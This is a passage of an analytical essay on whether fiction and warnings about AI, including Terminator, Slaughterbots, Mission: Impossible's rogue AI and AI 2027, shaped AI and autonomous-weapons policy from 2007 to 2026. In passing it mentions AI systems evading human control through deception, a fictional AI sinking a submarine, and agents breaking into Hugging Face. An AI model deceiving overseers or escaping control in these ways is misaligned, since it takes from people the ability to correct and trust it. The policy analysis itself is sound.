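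By 2007, journalists were using the *Terminator* films to illustrate reports on military robots. In 2009, a network of concerned scientists and philosophers took up the issue and asked established disarmament groups for help. According to Carpenter's interviewees, the groups refused because they feared that the public would treat the subject as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. They did not launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until April 2013. If the interviewees remember correctly, the films delayed the campaign, a kind of influence that people rarely mention when they discuss the power of stories.

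Once the groups had committed themselves, they adopted the name journalists were already using. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared the choice to a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." Otherwise they kept their distance from the films. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and in their reports for governments they discussed whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian.

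Delegates from 87 countries joined the discussion in Geneva. Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction wanted to discredit the campaign. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

Carpenter is sympathetic to the campaigners, and they had good reason to tell her that they relied on facts. People's statements at the meeting are easier to check than their motives. In a later article for Good Authority about their experiment on whether science fiction affects the debate over these weapons, she and Kevin Young accept that activists use images from popular culture to press their case. Campaigners may therefore argue differently to the public than to diplomats.

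The Future of Life Institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell took the opposite approach with *Slaughterbots*, a short film from November 2017. In it, a company executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire an explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers later use swarms of them to murder politicians and students. The drones do what they are told, so the film is about misuse and has little to do with machines that escape control. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies such weapons, objected that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for terrorists to steal and that defenders would find countermeasures.

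Campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva in the week of its release. But governments had already agreed in December 2016 to start formal talks on autonomous weapons, and the film came out as those talks began. In 2019 the participants settled on eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 the UN General Assembly voted by 152 to 4 for a resolution on these weapons. Small explosive drones were killing soldiers in Ukraine every day at the time, so diplomats had plenty of reason to vote for the resolution even if they had never heard of the film.

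The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but none existed when that year began. The group in Geneva had until a review conference scheduled for November 2026 to agree on the elements of a treaty. It works by consensus, so any of the large military powers can block a text.

### President Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. The same day the Associated Press reported that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI, "the Entity", which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said the film would have given Biden plenty more to worry about "if he hadn't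 already been concerned about what could go wrong" (Associated Press, carried by Fortune, 2023).

Reed was describing a president who was already concerned about AI, though many people have since repeated the anecdote as the story of how Tom Cruise brought about AI regulation. The report also gives more likely reasons. Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard what voice cloning could do. According to Fortune, his science advisers and his cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had repeatedly questioned technology executives and civil society groups.

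The dates also weaken the case that the film influenced the executive order. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. The White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May, and on 21 July it announced that it was working on the order. Unless Biden saw the film in its first nine days, that work had begun before he watched it.

One clause of the order does resemble the plot. The systems it covers include any that could evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a description that fits the Entity. But safety researchers had worried about deceptive systems for years, and they were among the people officials consulted. Most of the order deals with more routine matters, such as guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

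Reed isn't a neutral witness either. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* describes him as the official who led the order's creation, and says that he and Biden believed the big technology companies had become arrogant and Washington too compliant. That belief explains more of the order than the film does. An official who has to interest reporters in a long, technical document will naturally welcome a story about the president and a film.

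### Vice President Vance and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a paper co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat (2025) had opened that episode, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, by asking, among other things, when Skynet would be "fully operational". *The Terminator* was evidently the easiest way to introduce the scenario to listeners, although *AI 2027* was meant to be more realistic.

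Vance's remark is stronger evidence of exposure to *AI 2027* than most anecdotes, because it is his own account, given within weeks of publication. It is much weaker evidence of anything else. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. In the *AI 2027* ending where nearly everyone dies, the committee continues development for the same reason. Vance may have read the scenario as a warning about the race and still seen no way out of it.

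Vance's policy did not visibly change. In February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out, he had told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the administration published an action plan titled "Winning the Race". The scenario may have changed what Vance said in private. He had little chance to say so in the interview, because Douthat set existential risk aside when asking about AI's drawbacks, as Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* points out.

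### Von der Leyen and the argument about lock-in

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement about the "risk of extinction from AI" in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Critics treat the statement as part of the same narrative of catastrophe, although it is not itself a story. The speech shows that a politician whose role is close to a head of government's knew of the warning and publicly took it seriously.

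Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study the social effects of technology, argue that this narrative is already producing "political lock-in effects", in which an early choice makes the alternatives harder to adopt later. For example, a government that sets up an office to test for catastrophic risks will hire experts in those risks, who will design the tests and advise on the next law. People who think discrimination is more urgent will have no equivalent office to contact.

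This could happen, but most of the evidence Bareis and colleagues give for it is poor. Besides the speech, they mention that Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is a reasonable example, since a chair can shape a text. They also mention SB 1047, a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, which would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophes. The governor vetoed it, so it locked nothing in. Stranger still, they say that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move existential risk to the centre of policymaking in Washington. But Andreessen has ridiculed the fear of extinction, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

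Their research could not have measured lock-in either, because they studied the assumptions in 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, not what ministers did after reading them. They usefully criticised the papers for making many bold claims with little support and for rarely considering infrastructure or the power of large companies.

Their argument is better on how people reason about such futures. They borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's idea of a "foreshortening of the conditional". Somebody begins with "if AI escaped human control", and a few sentences later the "if" has gone and the audience is discussing an emergency. A short warning that gives no probability makes this easy. But people can prepare for something without assuming it will happen, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

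The AI Act, Europe's main law on AI, gives some support to each side. When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the statement, it dealt mostly with uses such as hiring, credit and policing. Negotiators later added rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and reached agreement in December 2023. The warnings of that year may have helped those rules pass, although ChatGPT would have forced legislators to deal with general-purpose models anyway.

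In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, while the rules for general-purpose models had applied since August. Someone who believed in lock-in would have predicted this, and it is better evidence than anything Bareis and colleagues cite. However, the Commission said the technical standards were not ready, and businesses had lobbied hard for a delay, both of which could have happened without anyone thinking about extinction.

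### Films as explanations after the fact

In all these cases, officials may have cited the story to explain a decision they had already made. A well-known film is a quick way to justify a policy, and mentioning one makes a politician seem more human. The table compares the date when each story reached the official or negotiators with the date of an earlier step towards the same policy.

| Story or warning | When it reached them | An earlier step |
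|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | June 1983 | Directive on protecting telecommunications, 1977 |
| *Slaughterbots* | November 2017 | Agreement to begin formal talks, December 2016 |
| *Mission: Impossible* | July 2023 or later | White House meeting with AI companies, May 2023 |
| *AI 2027* | April or May 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris, February 2025 |
| Statement on extinction | Between May and September 2023 | Proposal for the AI Act, April 2021 |

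The objection almost completely refutes the claim about Biden. It is less damaging to the claim about Reagan, who asked his question in front of witnesses more than a year before he signed anything, so he had no decision to justify yet. The existence of an earlier step also proves less than it seems to, since almost every policy has a precedent. The 1977 directive had been in force for six years before anyone rewrote it to cover computers.

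The written record may understate the influence of films. Reagan's listeners smirked when he described *WarGames*, and a civil servant who wanted colleagues to take a new policy seriously would have been unwise to mention the film in a memo. The film's absence from the drafts of NSDD-145 is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence on the directive.

A larger problem is that people tend to remember the films that were followed by a policy and forget the rest, which can make films seem more influential than they are. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and most of them led to no directive. A fair test would start with everything a leader watched or read, and would also check whether leaders who had watched other things adopted policies on the same subject.

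Institutions that study stories are also tempted to claim too much. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives*, a page about a research project that Kanta Dihal worked on, says that the project "led to impact on policy" and made policymakers aware of how stories affect perceptions of AI. It names participating organisations, including Boeing and UNESCO, but no decision that changed as a result.

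Nobody appears to have published a count of references to films in parliamentary debates about AI. A bare total would be misleading, even if it seemed more objective, because it wouldn't show who mentioned a film or whether they wanted more regulation or less. Speakers in Geneva referred to *The Terminator* several times in 2014, and a researcher counting those references might have concluded that the film was helping the campaign for a ban. But in 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords mentioned murderous robots in its report on AI to say how far popular culture was from the mundane reality.

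### The political texts of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, politicians who wanted to frighten people about AI no longer needed fiction. They could point to the agents that had broken into Hugging Face, or to researchers who said their own employers were gambling with everybody's lives. The main political texts of these months use vocabulary from researchers and campaigners to frame AI in very different ways.

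Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal AI department. Congress has not passed it. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That idea probably reached him from I. J. Good's successors in research rather than from Hollywood, since films have mostly left it out and a legislator who had learned about AI from them would more likely have started with robots or nuclear weapons.

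In an executive order of 29 September, the Trump administration told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" (November 2026). The legal definition of AI has not changed, so the term now covers software such as spam filters. Sanders's bill would prohibit superintelligence as a danger, whereas the order makes it the official name for something the government wants more of, in line with Trump's framing of AI as a race against China. The change also makes it harder to campaign in Washington for a ban on superintelligence, because campaigners must first explain that they do not mean all the software that federal agencies have just renamed.

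Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to framing AI as a runaway machine. On 30 November he called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. His office published the appeal under the title "We need to draw a line in the sand". Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Most of this would also satisfy people who blame reckless companies and have never worried about extinction, and that broad appeal is useful in a text that many governments have to sign.

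It is too early to tell what Burnham's appeal has changed, because Britain does not yet have an AI law that a story or a warning could have influenced. Business Quarter's "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation" (December 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September.
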